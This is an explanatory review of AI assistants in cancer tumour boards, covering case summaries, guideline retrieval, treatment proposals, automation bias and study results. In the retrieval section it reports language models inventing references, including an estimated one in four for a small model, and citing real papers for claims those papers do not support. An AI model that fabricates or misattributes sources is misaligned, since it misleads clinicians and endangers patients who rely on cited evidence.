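# AI assistants in tumour boards: what they add and how to keep physicians from over-relying on them

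## What a tumour board does and where AI enters

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which specialists from different branches of cancer medicine review patients' cases and agree on a recommendation for each one. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting. Cancer treatment now spans surgery, radiotherapy, drugs and genetic testing, and no single doctor masters them all. Since about 2023, researchers and some hospitals have tried AI assistants that summarise cases, find evidence or propose treatments for clinicians to review. These assistants are now usually built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. They can save reading time and sometimes catch what people miss. They can also give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, and the board may follow them.

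### Who attends, and for which patients

*Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026), a review by thoracic surgeons in São Paulo, lists a board's core members as a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats with drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, who examines the tissue. Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists, nutritionists and geneticists support them. Hospitals usually run a separate board for each tumour site, such as breast or lung. A molecular tumour board, which chooses treatment based on a tumour's genetic findings, needs a different mix of people. *Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer* describes a weekly one in Zurich that includes bioinformaticians, human geneticists and molecular biologists as well as oncologists and pathologists.

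Tumour boards have little time for each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,455 UK staff from the summer of 2025. For most cancers, the typical meeting had 11 to 20 people, lasted one to two hours and covered 21 to 40 patients. Breast cancer boards typically covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or about one and a half to three minutes each.

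NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020) aims to free meeting time by sorting patients beforehand. Every patient stays on the board's list, but the board does not discuss those whose needs match an agreed standard of care, meaning a point in treatment where a recognised guideline settles what to offer. It discusses the rest: patients with complex disease or psychosocial difficulties, patients whose wishes conflict with the standard, and anyone a clinician is unsure about. Uptake has been low. In the Royal College of Radiologists survey, only 46% of staff who answered the question had heard of the guidance, and 13% of those reported full adoption in the meetings they attended.

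This sorting takes routine cases out of the discussion. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies, found that language models agree most closely with boards on routine cases. A board that sorts its patients well will therefore use its assistant mostly for the cases where the assistant is weakest.

### From referral to recommendation

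A case starts with the treating doctor, who refers the patient and, under the NHS guidance, answers for the accuracy of what the board receives. A coordinator and the board's members then gather the record, and designated specialists report the scans and the tissue samples. NHS England allows a board to list a patient without discussion only when it holds a minimum set of data:

- the date of diagnosis and how doctors made it
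- the stage (how far the cancer has spread) and the investigations behind it
- the tissue diagnosis and any relevant genetic tests
- other illnesses, and performance status, a score for how well the patient manages daily life
- suitability for clinical trials
- the patient's wishes, if known, and any special circumstances
- the recommendation and the treatment pathway

Most of these items also make a sensible checklist for the patients the board does discuss. A named clinician or a small triage group selects those patients.

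The record often arrives incomplete. In the UK survey, 44% of respondents named referral forms with too little detail as a frequent problem, and 40% named missing pathology results. An assistant that reads only the files it receives lacks the same information.

At the meeting, a clinician presents the patient and each specialist interprets the findings in their own field. The Zurich board reviews the clinical data, earlier treatments, performance status and genetic profile. It then weighs standard treatments, drug licences, trial evidence, drug availability and open trials, and records the result in a structured report.

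That report is advice, and in Zurich, as under the NHS guidance, the treating clinician and the patient make the decision. They do not always follow the board's recommendation. *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines* cites a study in which clinicians fully carried out the recommendation in 72% of cases; a patient's poor or worsening condition was among the reasons for departing from it. At a thoracic board that the São Paulo review cites, adherence was 97%. So an AI assistant's proposal changes treatment only if the board adopts it and the clinician and patient then agree to it. These two checks are less independent if the board and the treating doctor both work from the same AI-written summary.

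### What discussion adds: the 71.8 Gy case

*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from recorded tumour boards to test AI models. In one case, an early proposal for a patient with prostate cancer was to irradiate the prostate bed again, which is the tissue that remains where a surgeon has removed the prostate. The radiation oncologist then identified an earlier dose of 71.8 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation), about as much as a full course of radiotherapy after prostate surgery delivers. A second full course would put the bladder and rectum, which lie next to the prostate bed, at risk of serious injury.

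The board dropped the proposal and, after 32 turns of discussion, settled on surveillance guided by the PSA doubling time. PSA, or prostate-specific antigen, is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to follow the disease. The faster it doubles, the faster the cancer is probably growing.

More radiotherapy is a reasonable suggestion when prostate cancer may have returned at its original site. In this case the earlier dose ruled it out, and the person who raised it was the member whose daily work includes asking about earlier doses. Another member might have seen "previous radiotherapy" in the notes and read on without asking about the dose. The main advantage of a room of specialists over one well-informed individual is that each specialist knows which facts would rule out a plan in their own field.

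The São Paulo review gives some idea of how often this happens, which a single case that researchers chose as an illustration cannot show. Boards changed the planned treatment in 25.7% of 413 cases at one Brazilian hospital, and in 40% of lung and 26% of oesophageal cancer cases at the thoracic board mentioned above. Some of these changes may have made no difference to the patient or even been mistakes.

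The correction also depends on someone speaking up. The same review reports a Brazilian survey of 206 professionals in which 21.1% of physicians and 32.7% of other staff felt hesitant to voice their opinions at the board. UK respondents complained of colleagues who attend online while doing other work. A radiation oncologist distracted by email might have let the first plan through.

### The three jobs of an AI assistant

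Products tend to bundle several functions. TrustedMDT, a system from the University of Oxford, has separate components for summarising the record, determining the stage and drafting a treatment plan. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Advancing Tumor Boards, Care Coordination, and Treatment Planning?* (2026), the radiation oncologist Margarita Racsa divides the uses into preparing charts before the meeting, comparing cases with guidelines during it, and documenting the recommendation afterwards. Dividing them into summarising, finding evidence and proposing treatment is more useful for deciding what to check, because each fails in its own way.

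Summarising the record means turning hundreds of pages of notes and reports into a page or less. A clinician has to check the summary for wrong statements and for omissions, which are much harder to spot. A link from each sentence to its source helps the reader verify what the summary contains, but not find what the model left out. In the prostate case, a summary that mentioned "prior radiotherapy to the prostate bed" without the dose would have been accurate but nearly useless. It is safer to identify the facts that could overturn the plan, such as earlier doses, the current stage or a genetic result, and check them in the original reports. Racsa suggests that the software could also show each specialist the verbatim report, so that they interpret it themselves. The stage needs particular scrutiny because a summary presents it as a plain fact, although a person or program has worked it out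 from scans and tissue. AI-drafted minutes of the meeting are also summaries, so someone who was in the room should read them before they enter the record.

Finding evidence means locating the guidelines, papers and clinical trials that bear on the patient. Many tools use retrieval, in which the software gives the model passages from guidelines or papers to base its answer on, and clinicians can check the answer against them. The clinician should open the passage and confirm that it exists, comes from the current version and supports the claim. The evidence also has to fit the patient. A trial result in patients who had never had chemotherapy may not apply to someone on a third course, and a suggested trial may have closed. Evidence questions seem to be hard for models. Li and colleagues tested nine models on single questions from real boards. The best one made unsupported claims in 11.8%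 of its answers overall, but in 23.5% when it discussed evidence and 31.5% when it suggested trials. The models worked only from the case material and their general knowledge. Another AI model graded the answers and counted a claim as unsupported if neither the case material nor the specialist's real answer backed it, so some of the claims may have been true.

Proposing treatment depends on the other two jobs and also requires judgement. An error in the summary carries over into the plan, which can still look well argued. So the clinician has to check the facts and the guideline behind a proposal, and then whether it suits this patient: how frail they are, what they want and what the hospital can offer. Konzmann and colleagues describe a study in which the model and the board often disagreed because such details were missing from the prompt. They also cite a study on brain tumours in which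 GPT-4 tended to recommend treatment whenever the case was unclear. It is therefore worth checking whether a proposal includes the option of doing less, such as watching and waiting, which the board chose in the prostate case.

### Automation bias, anchoring, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, gives the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Psychologists distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice. For instance, an assistant proposes re-irradiation and the board agrees, although the earlier dose is in the record. In an error of omission, people miss something because the tool did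 not flag it, as when the assistant's summary has no warning about earlier radiotherapy and so nobody opens the old treatment file.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct warnings cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Prescribing alerts are much simpler than an LLM's case summary, so the percentages will not carry over to tumour boards. The result on missing warnings is still a reason for care, because it means that clinicians can be less watchful with a tool that fails to warn them than with no tool.

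Anchoring is the pull of the first opinion on later judgement. A senior surgeon who speaks first can cause it without any AI involved. If an assistant's plan to re-irradiate is on the screen when the discussion opens, the members may spend their three minutes on dose and technique and never ask whether to irradiate at all. Unlike automation bias, anchoring also affects careful people. A clinician can verify every fact in the AI's plan and still end up closer to that plan than they would have without seeing it.

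Both of these are tendencies, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in a particular case, and identifying them requires knowing whether the advice was right. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, as a board would if it adopted the re-irradiation plan because an assistant recommended it. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small study in a working head and neck tumour board, the board made its decision for each of 17 patients before seeing the recommendations of two language models. For one patient, the AI's answer drew attention to a follow-up examination that had not yet taken place, and the board improved its recommendation. Dismissing that point would have been under-reliance, and the board could have missed the improvement.

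The same clinicians can trust AI too much for one task and doubt it for another. In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) watched 16 oncologists prepare tumour board cases with two AI systems. The oncologists were often overconfident in the AI's summaries and sceptical of its treatment recommendations, and links to the sources did not align their trust with what the systems could do. Some scepticism about recommended treatments is healthy, but the trust in summaries is more worrying because everything the board does afterwards depends on them.

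### How far use has spread by late 2026

In routine use, AI mostly gathers and summarises information. In Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration*, the chief information officer of Stanford's hospital system says that its clinicians already use AI-generated summaries in tumour board meetings. Stanford sees 4,000 tumour board patients a year, but the officer does not say how many of them get such a summary. A disclaimer limits the product presented on the same page, Microsoft's healthcare agent orchestrator, to research and development. Gallagher (2026) reported in November, in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, that a community oncology panellist at a US conference also saw the clearest gains so far in assembling information from scattered documents.

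Individual clinicians have gone further than their institutions in using AI. For *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) invited all 42 cancer doctors in Luxembourg to take a survey. All 25 who answered had used LLMs, and five used them for clinical decision support. In *The AI That's Already Here*, the Association of Cancer Care Centers, an American professional body, reports that 55% of its survey respondents were using AI tools that their organisation had not officially approved. Both surveys cover cancer care in general, but they suggest that a board may have AI-written text in front of it before anyone has formally introduced a tool. Whoever is planning an introduction should ask about that first.

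AI tools that propose treatment are still being tested in pilots and studies. In October 2026, no AI tool had approval to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026). The three specialists whose talks the article covers agreed that responsibility stays with the clinician. Oxford's pilot of TrustedMDT uses anonymous cases and then simulated meetings, and the university says the tool needs further evaluation before clinical use. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded comparison in Hyderabad, in which researchers ran ChatGPT in parallel with a real board on 106 cases.

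Most of the published evidence is retrospective. Of the 31 studies Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 compared an LLM's recommendations with decisions real boards had made, mostly after the fact. More than half of the models in these studies belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1, several generations older than those on sale now. Summaries have also been tested retrospectively. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, a study at the Mayo Clinic, linked the tool to shorter review times but did not conclude that the summaries were safe or ready for routine clinical use.

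## Preparing the patient summary

Preparing one case for a tumour board takes from five minutes to more than an hour (Yim, Damm and colleagues, *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians spend much of that time reading. Among 1,180 patients of Stanford's thoracic tumour board, the typical record covered 8.5 years and more than 3,000 clinical events (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, *VISTA Architect*, 2026). An AI assistant can read and sort the record, but a clinician who checks a summary instead of writing one can miss things they would have had to look up to write it.

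### From scattered notes to a timeline

VISTA Architect is a Stanford system that builds such summaries, and its published design shows the steps in unusual detail.

1. **Collecting.** The software gathers notes, scan reports, procedures and drug records, and keeps a link to each original document. This step needs no language model.
2. **Extracting.** It splits the record into segments. An LLM turns each segment into events, such as an operation or a scan result, and each event keeps a link to its source.
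3. **Merging.** One operation may appear in the surgeon's note, a discharge letter and years of clinic letters. The software combines these mentions into one event and dates it by when it happened. A letter from 2026 may be the only document that mentions radiotherapy from 2013.
4. **Grouping.** It arranges the events into phases, such as diagnosis, first treatment and follow-up, and notes why each treatment ended.
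5. **Writing.** It produces the summary and a set of fields, such as current drugs and date of the last CT scan. A clinician can go from a statement to the document behind it.

Kiiskinen and colleagues used GPT-5, which had also produced part of the output, to check 15 items per patient. It marked 96.4% of them correct. Accuracy was 99.1% for earlier radiotherapy and lowest, at 92.1%, for the date of the last CT scan. The 637 errors amount to about one for every two patients. Some came from confusing a diagnostic biopsy with a cancer operation, and others from scans that were suspicious for spread but did not confirm it. Clinicians reviewed 480 of GPT-5's marks and disagreed with none, though they were unsure about 4.6%.

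The merging step seems to matter a great deal. On 30 of the patients, the researchers also tried searching the raw record by keyword for each question and passing the results to the same models. Only about 67% of the answers were correct. Keyword search scored 37% on previous surgery, compared with 97% for the timeline, and between 33% and 73% on radiotherapy, compared with 100%. A keyword search returns scattered mentions from different years, and the model has to work out each time which of them describe the same event. A hospital choosing a tool should therefore ask whether it builds a timeline or searches the notes for each question.

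Links to sources vary in quality too. Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic liked having them, but *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* reports that they were sometimes unreliable and did not always lead to the primary source. The link behind "stage IIIA" should open the scan or pathology report, because a clinic letter that repeats the stage only confirms that somebody wrote it down. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that researchers evaluate traceability less consistently than task performance.

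### Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator

The Mayo Clinic tested the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO), which splits the work among agents, LLM-based programs that each handle one kind of task. In *Demo*, Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) describe agents for patient history, radiology, pathology, staging, guidelines and clinical trials. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, selects the agents a case needs. Clinicians make requests in Microsoft Teams and can use the patient history agent on its own to get a timeline with citations.

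At launch, Microsoft named Stanford, Johns Hopkins, Providence Genomics, Mass General Brigham and the University of Wisconsin as places exploring the product. Stanford's thoracic board now routinely uses automated summaries developed at Stanford. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board* (Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues) describes how staff first produced AI summaries by hand for display in the meeting, then deployed an automated tool and monitored it.

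### Scoring a summary fact by fact

Two good summaries of the same patient can share hardly a sentence, so comparing their wording says little. Blondeel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scoring method called TBFact that compares facts. An LLM breaks the AI's summary and a clinician's reference summary into single facts and rates each fact's importance. It then checks whether the other summary supports the fact. Full support earns one point, partial support half a point. Two scores follow:

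- **Recall** = points for the reference facts ÷ number of reference facts. It measures completeness.
- **Precision** = points for the AI's facts ÷ number of the AI's facts. It falls when the AI adds things that the reference does not contain.

In an invented example, the reference summary for a woman with lung cancer has 11 facts: her age, the tumour type and location, stage IIIA, no EGFR mutation (a genetic change that some drugs target), involved lymph nodes, a clear brain scan, good performance status, adequate lung function, past smoking, a blood thinner, and 50 Gy of radiotherapy to the right breast in 2013. Five of these count as highly important: tumour type, stage, EGFR result, performance status and the radiotherapy. Three AI summaries each state 14 true facts.

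| AI summary | Recall | Precision | Recall on the five important facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits the radiotherapy | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| B: omits the smoking | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| C: mentions the radiotherapy but not the dose | 10.5/11 = 0.95 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 4.5/5 = 0.90 |

A and B get the same overall scores, but A could harm the patient. Its ten correct facts describe a fairly fit woman whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes but not the brain, so radiotherapy with chemotherapy, a standard option for such patients, looks reasonable. The missing fact could change the dose or rule out the plan, because part of her right lung may already have received radiation. C has the best overall scores but leaves out the dose, which was the deciding fact in the 71.8 Gy case.

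Scoring important facts separately helps if the importance labels are right. In Microsoft's validation, the LLM's label matched the human one exactly in only 60% of cases, though it was within one level in 93%. Yim and colleagues, who developed TBFact further, concluded that giving every fact equal weight does not reproduce an expert's overall judgement, even if a model could extract and grade each fact perfectly. A hospital would do better to add a pass-or-fail test for facts like earlier radiotherapy alongside the average score.

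### What HAO's scores mean

Blondeel and colleagues tested the patient history agent on 71 patients. With a prompt written for tumour boards, recall was 0.71 overall and 0.84 on highly important facts. With a generic prompt, recall on highly important facts fell to 0.66.

The paper also reports that the summaries contained 94% of the important facts, counting partial matches as full ones. It calls the 0.84 "strict", but its scoring rule gives partial matches half a point. If that rule produced the 0.84, the summaries contained about 74% of the important facts in full and another 20% in part. Either way, about 6% were missing, which is roughly 49 of 816 facts, or two for every three patients.

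Overall precision was 0.45, mostly because the agent's summaries were longer. The agent produced about 61 facts per patient and the clinicians 22. The patient's notes supported 96.3% of the agent's facts, and most of the rest were reasonable inferences from several notes. The agent therefore rarely invented facts, but 61 facts are a lot for a board that has three minutes per patient.

The recall score also excludes about a quarter of the reference facts, which the researchers removed before scoring because the available notes did not support them. Removing patients' identities had stripped out some documents. One excluded fact was a patient's fatigue during chemotherapy, which someone mentioned at the meeting but was not in the exported record. Excluding such facts is fair for testing the software, but a board that replaced the clinician's presentation with the AI's summary would lose them.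 If they counted as missing, overall recall would drop from 0.71 to about 0.53.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Omissions appear to be more common than hallucinations, which are statements that the record does not support. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. Omissions are also harder to catch, because the reader has to go through the record, decide what matters and check whether the summary includes it, whereas checking for a hallucination only requires looking for the summary's statement in the record. Board members see only the summary on the screen, and it reads just as smoothly with a fact missing.

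Experts who have the patient's record can also rate incomplete summaries generously. In one of Yim and colleagues' datasets, summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 44% of the points for including facts from the reference, yet oncologists rated them 3.6 out of 5 overall. Some of the missing facts were probably dispensable, but the physicians' ratings also followed the share of correct statements more closely than the share of reference facts included, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to find omissions.

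Physicians can also miss plain errors. In another example from the same study, an oncologist's own summary placed a lung cancer biopsy in the right upper lobe, while the AI's summary placed the cancer in the left upper lobe. One of the two was presumably wrong, but the same oncologist rated the AI's summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

Many omissions happen before the model writes anything. Yim and colleagues traced low completeness to files that exceeded the model's input limit. For two datasets they supplied only the 30 most recent notes, and for the Stanford cases only notes from a 180-day window. The Mayo Clinic used up to the 1,000 most recent notes. Cut-offs like these drop the oldest documents first, which are the ones likely to record an old course of radiotherapy. About a third of the patients in the VISTA study had a history of radiotherapy. A better prompt will not help if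 the software never receives the 2013 treatment record and no later note mentions the treatment.

Software can also search for omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record clinicians would include in their own summaries. The model picks the 100 most important sentences in a new record, and an LLM checks whether the AI's summary covers them. In a blinded test on 25 admissions, clinicians reviewed up to ten flagged sentences per summary and confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance. The check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. The study used internal medicine patients. Because the model learns from what clinicians usually write, it may rank an unusual but decisive detail too low. It also can't flag information missing from the notes it receives.

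Human summaries also have gaps, and in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* the AI pointed out a missing examination. It is therefore fair to compare AI summaries with the ones boards use now. Blondeel and colleagues judged their agent's summaries as informative as existing ones, but the Mayo study did not establish that the tool was at least as good as manual review.

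### How much time it saves

In the most relevant measurement, from the Mayo Clinic, oncology fellows needed 13.6 minutes less per patient to review HAO's summary than to write their own. They may already have known some of the cases, which would exaggerate the time saved.

Other evidence of time savings is weaker. VISTA processed 30 patients in 2.2 minutes, while a clinician took 40 to 60 minutes per patient to establish the correct answers for the test. Kiiskinen and colleagues say the saving in practice is still unknown, because the 2.2 minutes include no human checking. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes automatic summaries in a radiation oncology service. Clinicians there reported time savings in a survey after a month, but also complained of occasional inaccuracies. Studies cited by Konzmann and colleagues found that older software without LLMs significantly shortened preparation for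 prostate cancer boards.

Checking an AI-drafted summary can take as much time as the draft saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports but saved no time, because they still had to verify everything. That study had 24 cases and did not involve cancer, but clinicians on a tumour board are just as responsible for what they present.

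Many of the larger promises are not backed by measurements. In Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI orchestrator, begins with cancer care*, a University of Wisconsin radiologist predicted that HAO would cut review from hours to minutes. Roche, which sells tumour board software, relies on clinicians' impressions that an AI summary tool reduces preparation time. In CancerNetwork's *AI-Driven Pre-Meeting Summaries Streamline Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), a radiation oncologist describes the benefit without giving figures. The conference panellist whom Gallagher quotes on finding key details faster also gives no figures.

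### A checking routine

The following routine is based on the errors above, but no trial has tested it as a whole. A named clinician should carry it out before the meeting.

1. **Check what the software read.** Look at the dates of the earliest and latest documents, any cut-off, and whether records from other hospitals are there.
2. **List the main events before reading the summary.** From the original record, note every cancer diagnosis, operation, course of radiotherapy and drug treatment. Then compare the list with the timeline. Following the summary's links cannot replace this step.
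3. **Open the source for every item in the table below**, even if the summary looks right.
4. **Write "not found" where something is missing.** The panellist in Gallagher's report warned that an agent that cannot find a biomarker should not treat it as negative.
5. **Ask the treating clinician what the record lacks**, such as recent symptoms or a change in the patient's wishes.

| Always verify | Where to look | Typical error |
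|---|---|---|
| Tumour type, site and side | Pathology and scan reports | Left and right swapped |
| Stage and date of last scan | Latest scan reports, including outside ones | Suspected spread given as confirmed; an older scan used |
| Earlier radiotherapy | Radiotherapy department's treatment record | Course, body site or dose missing |
| Earlier surgery | Operation note | Biopsy listed as removal of the tumour |
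| Drug treatments | Prescribing record and latest clinic letter | Planned treatment listed as given |
| Genetic and other biomarkers | Laboratory report | "Not tested" read as negative |
| Performance status, other illnesses, allergies | Recent assessment, confirmed with the patient | Out-of-date information |

If these checks take 14 minutes per patient, they cancel out the time saving measured at the Mayo Clinic. A hospital should time the whole process, including the checks, before it assumes the assistant will shorten preparation. Patients whom the board lists without discussion need the same checks, since no specialist will question their summary at the meeting.

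## Searching the literature and guidelines

A language model can answer a treatment question from its training data alone, but the answer will miss anything published after that data was collected, and nobody can trace the model's statements to their sources. Retrieval, which gives the model passages from guidelines or papers, addresses both problems, but only if the passages are the right ones and someone checks them.

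### How retrieval works

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, released every part of a retrieval system they built for the German guideline on oral cancer, so it makes a good example. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the 156-page guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a clinician types a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. It also runs an ordinary keyword search and merges the two sets of results. A second model then reorders the best 20 passages, and the top five go to the LLM, which writes an answer and cites them. The LLM receives no other part of the guideline, so a decisive passage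 ranked sixth doesn't reach it.

Each step can fail in a different way. The examples below use the invented patient from the previous section, a woman with stage IIIA lung cancer, no EGFR mutation and earlier radiotherapy to the right breast.

| Step | Possible fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It leaves out a fact that changes the answer | Nobody mentions the breast radiotherapy, so the search returns advice for patients who have never had any |
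| Search | The collection holds an outdated guideline | A 2016 guideline lacks durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug that later became standard after chemoradiotherapy |
| Selection of passages | Wrong passage, or a trial in a different population | A trial of osimertinib that enrolled only patients with an EGFR mutation |
| Answer | The claim goes further than the passage | The trial delayed the cancer's growth; the answer promises longer survival |
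| Citation | The source does not support the claim, or does not exist | A plausible title and journal with no paper behind them |

An outdated guideline is the hardest of these to notice because the passage is genuine, fits the question and supports the answer. Only the version date shows that it is outdated. Vollmer and colleagues scored answers against the March 2021 edition of the guideline, so an answer could get full marks and still be out of date.

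### How often the steps fail

The most detailed measurements come from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed the facts that an adequate answer to each one needs. Eighteen medical experts then traced those facts through the system, which searched PubMed (the main database of medical papers), textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and passed 16 passages to the model.

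Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the needed facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. The models also selected poorly from these passages. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant ones, and 59% of the passages it cited were irrelevant.

Among GPT-4o's references, 11% came from none of the retrieved passages. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and could not find 13% of the sample anywhere. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 35% and 77%. If the samples are typical, GPT-4o invented roughly one in 70 of all its references and Llama one in four.

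Retrieval made the answers a little worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%. When the search missed a needed fact, the models tended to leave it out, even if they had included it when answering from memory. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. A reader who clicked the link would have found a real paper with the right drug and dose, and could have missed the error.

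In a later revision of the paper, which covers newer models, GPT-5.4 scored five percentage points lower on published clinical cases with ordinary retrieval than without it. Kim and colleagues then had each model draft an answer and search with that draft, and they filtered out irrelevant passages. This recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than without retrieval. In one such search, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the draft favoured a different infection and the search never found the evidence for the right one. A tumour board faces the same risk if the assistant proposes a treatment and then looks for papers about it, so a second search for reasons against the proposal is worthwhile.

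The study used general medical questions, most of which strong models can already answer without retrieval. Retrieval should help more with questions about a drug approval from last month or a hospital's own protocol, but the study did not test these or commercial search tools.

Vollmer and colleagues got much better results when they put 50 questions about oral cancer to five models, each with and without retrieval. Recall for the top five passages was 92%. Another LLM, blinded to which answers had used retrieval, found invented or contradictory content in 42% of the answers without it and 4% of those with it. With retrieval, accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models and only slightly in DeepSeek and GPT-5.

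The difference is probably due to what the software searched. Vollmer and colleagues wrote every question from the only guideline in the collection, so it always contained the answer. A tumour board may ask a question that the guidelines don't answer, and when there are many guidelines, the software must also pick the right one. Oncology News' *Tumour board–inspired AI system improves interpretation of oncology guidelines* describes a system that picked the right guideline for 94 of 100 test questions and answered 90 correctly.

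For routine questions, searching a small collection of current guidelines therefore looks safer than searching everything. A hospital can test this on its own past cases by running the same model with and without retrieval, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and repeating the test whenever the model or the collection changes.

### The Gemini and MedGemma study

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested two Google models on the records of 300 patients. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, also received the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal cancer guidelines. MedGemma 27B, a smaller model with medical training that a hospital can run on its own computers, received no guidelines. Because the models also differ in size and training, the comparison doesn't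 isolate the effect of the guidelines. The table shows how often each model chose the same type of treatment as the board.

| Model | With the guidelines | Without the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.0% | Not tested |
| MedGemma 27B | Not tested | 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on a setting |

Two senior board members, who did not know which model had written each recommendation, judged 2.3% of Gemini's recommendations harmful, compared with 12.3% or 14.7% of MedGemma's.

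The gap may be due to the guidelines or to the difference between the models. Gemini could have scored 85% without the guidelines, and MedGemma might have caught up if it had been given them. Only testing both of those combinations could settle this. Farzaliyeva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that their local MedGemma set-up could not process a text as long as the guidelines, about 85,000 tokens.

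A more basic problem is that the study used no retrieval, so it cannot measure retrieval's effect. Gemini received the complete guidelines in every prompt, and no software had to select passages. This may well be the better method for a single cancer type, since there is no search that could miss the right passage, although the model can still overlook or misapply it.

Gemini matched the board in 44 more patients than MedGemma did at its recommended setting. Nearly all of that difference comes from the 84 patients for whom the board chose active surveillance. Gemini agreed with the board in 75 of them and MedGemma in 33. In 49 of its 51 disagreements, MedGemma proposed chemotherapy of the kind given before or after surgery. A guideline that specifies who can do without chemotherapy would explain this pattern, but so would a model with better judgement.

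### Guideline assistants from professional societies

Clinicians can already search some guidelines this way. In May 2025 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and Google Cloud (2025) announced the ASCO Guidelines Assistant, which runs on Gemini models and takes follow-up questions. In The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*, ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, explains that the assistant draws only on ASCO's guidelines and should notify the user when they contain no answer. Each answer links to the guideline, with the supporting sentences highlighted, and Hudis thinks users should always click the link.

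The highlighting lets clinicians quickly check whether the guideline supports the answer, but they still have to judge whether the recommendation is current and fits the patient. Hudis says that ASCO has published updates irregularly, so even a correctly quoted recommendation may predate the trial that overturned it. If the assistant finds no answer, that means only that ASCO has no guideline on the point, and another society may have one. Hudis gives no accuracy figures, mentions that early users found answers that fell short, and does not intend the tool for clinical decision support. A board can use it to find the relevant page of a guideline, but should not use it to decide treatment.

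Doximity, an American online network for physicians, is adding ASCO's guidelines to its own assistant, including "living guidelines" that expert panels update on a regular schedule. As more products include the same guideline, a hospital should ask each supplier how soon updates appear and whether the assistant's answers show the guideline's version date.

Some boards search the literature during the meeting. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?*, Matthew Matasar of Rutgers Cancer Institute describes using retrieval tools such as OpenEvidence in live discussions. This is convenient when an unexpected question comes up, but a board with three minutes per patient will rarely open the sources. If the answer could change the plan, someone should check it against those sources before the recommendation becomes final.

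### Molecular tumour boards

Molecular tumour boards have the most to search for. One patient with rectal cancer at the board in Augsburg, Germany, had nine mutations. For each one, somebody has to find out whether it drives the cancer, whether a drug targets it, and whether that drug has worked in this type of tumour. Many patients at molecular boards have already had the standard treatments, so guidelines often contain little that can help them.

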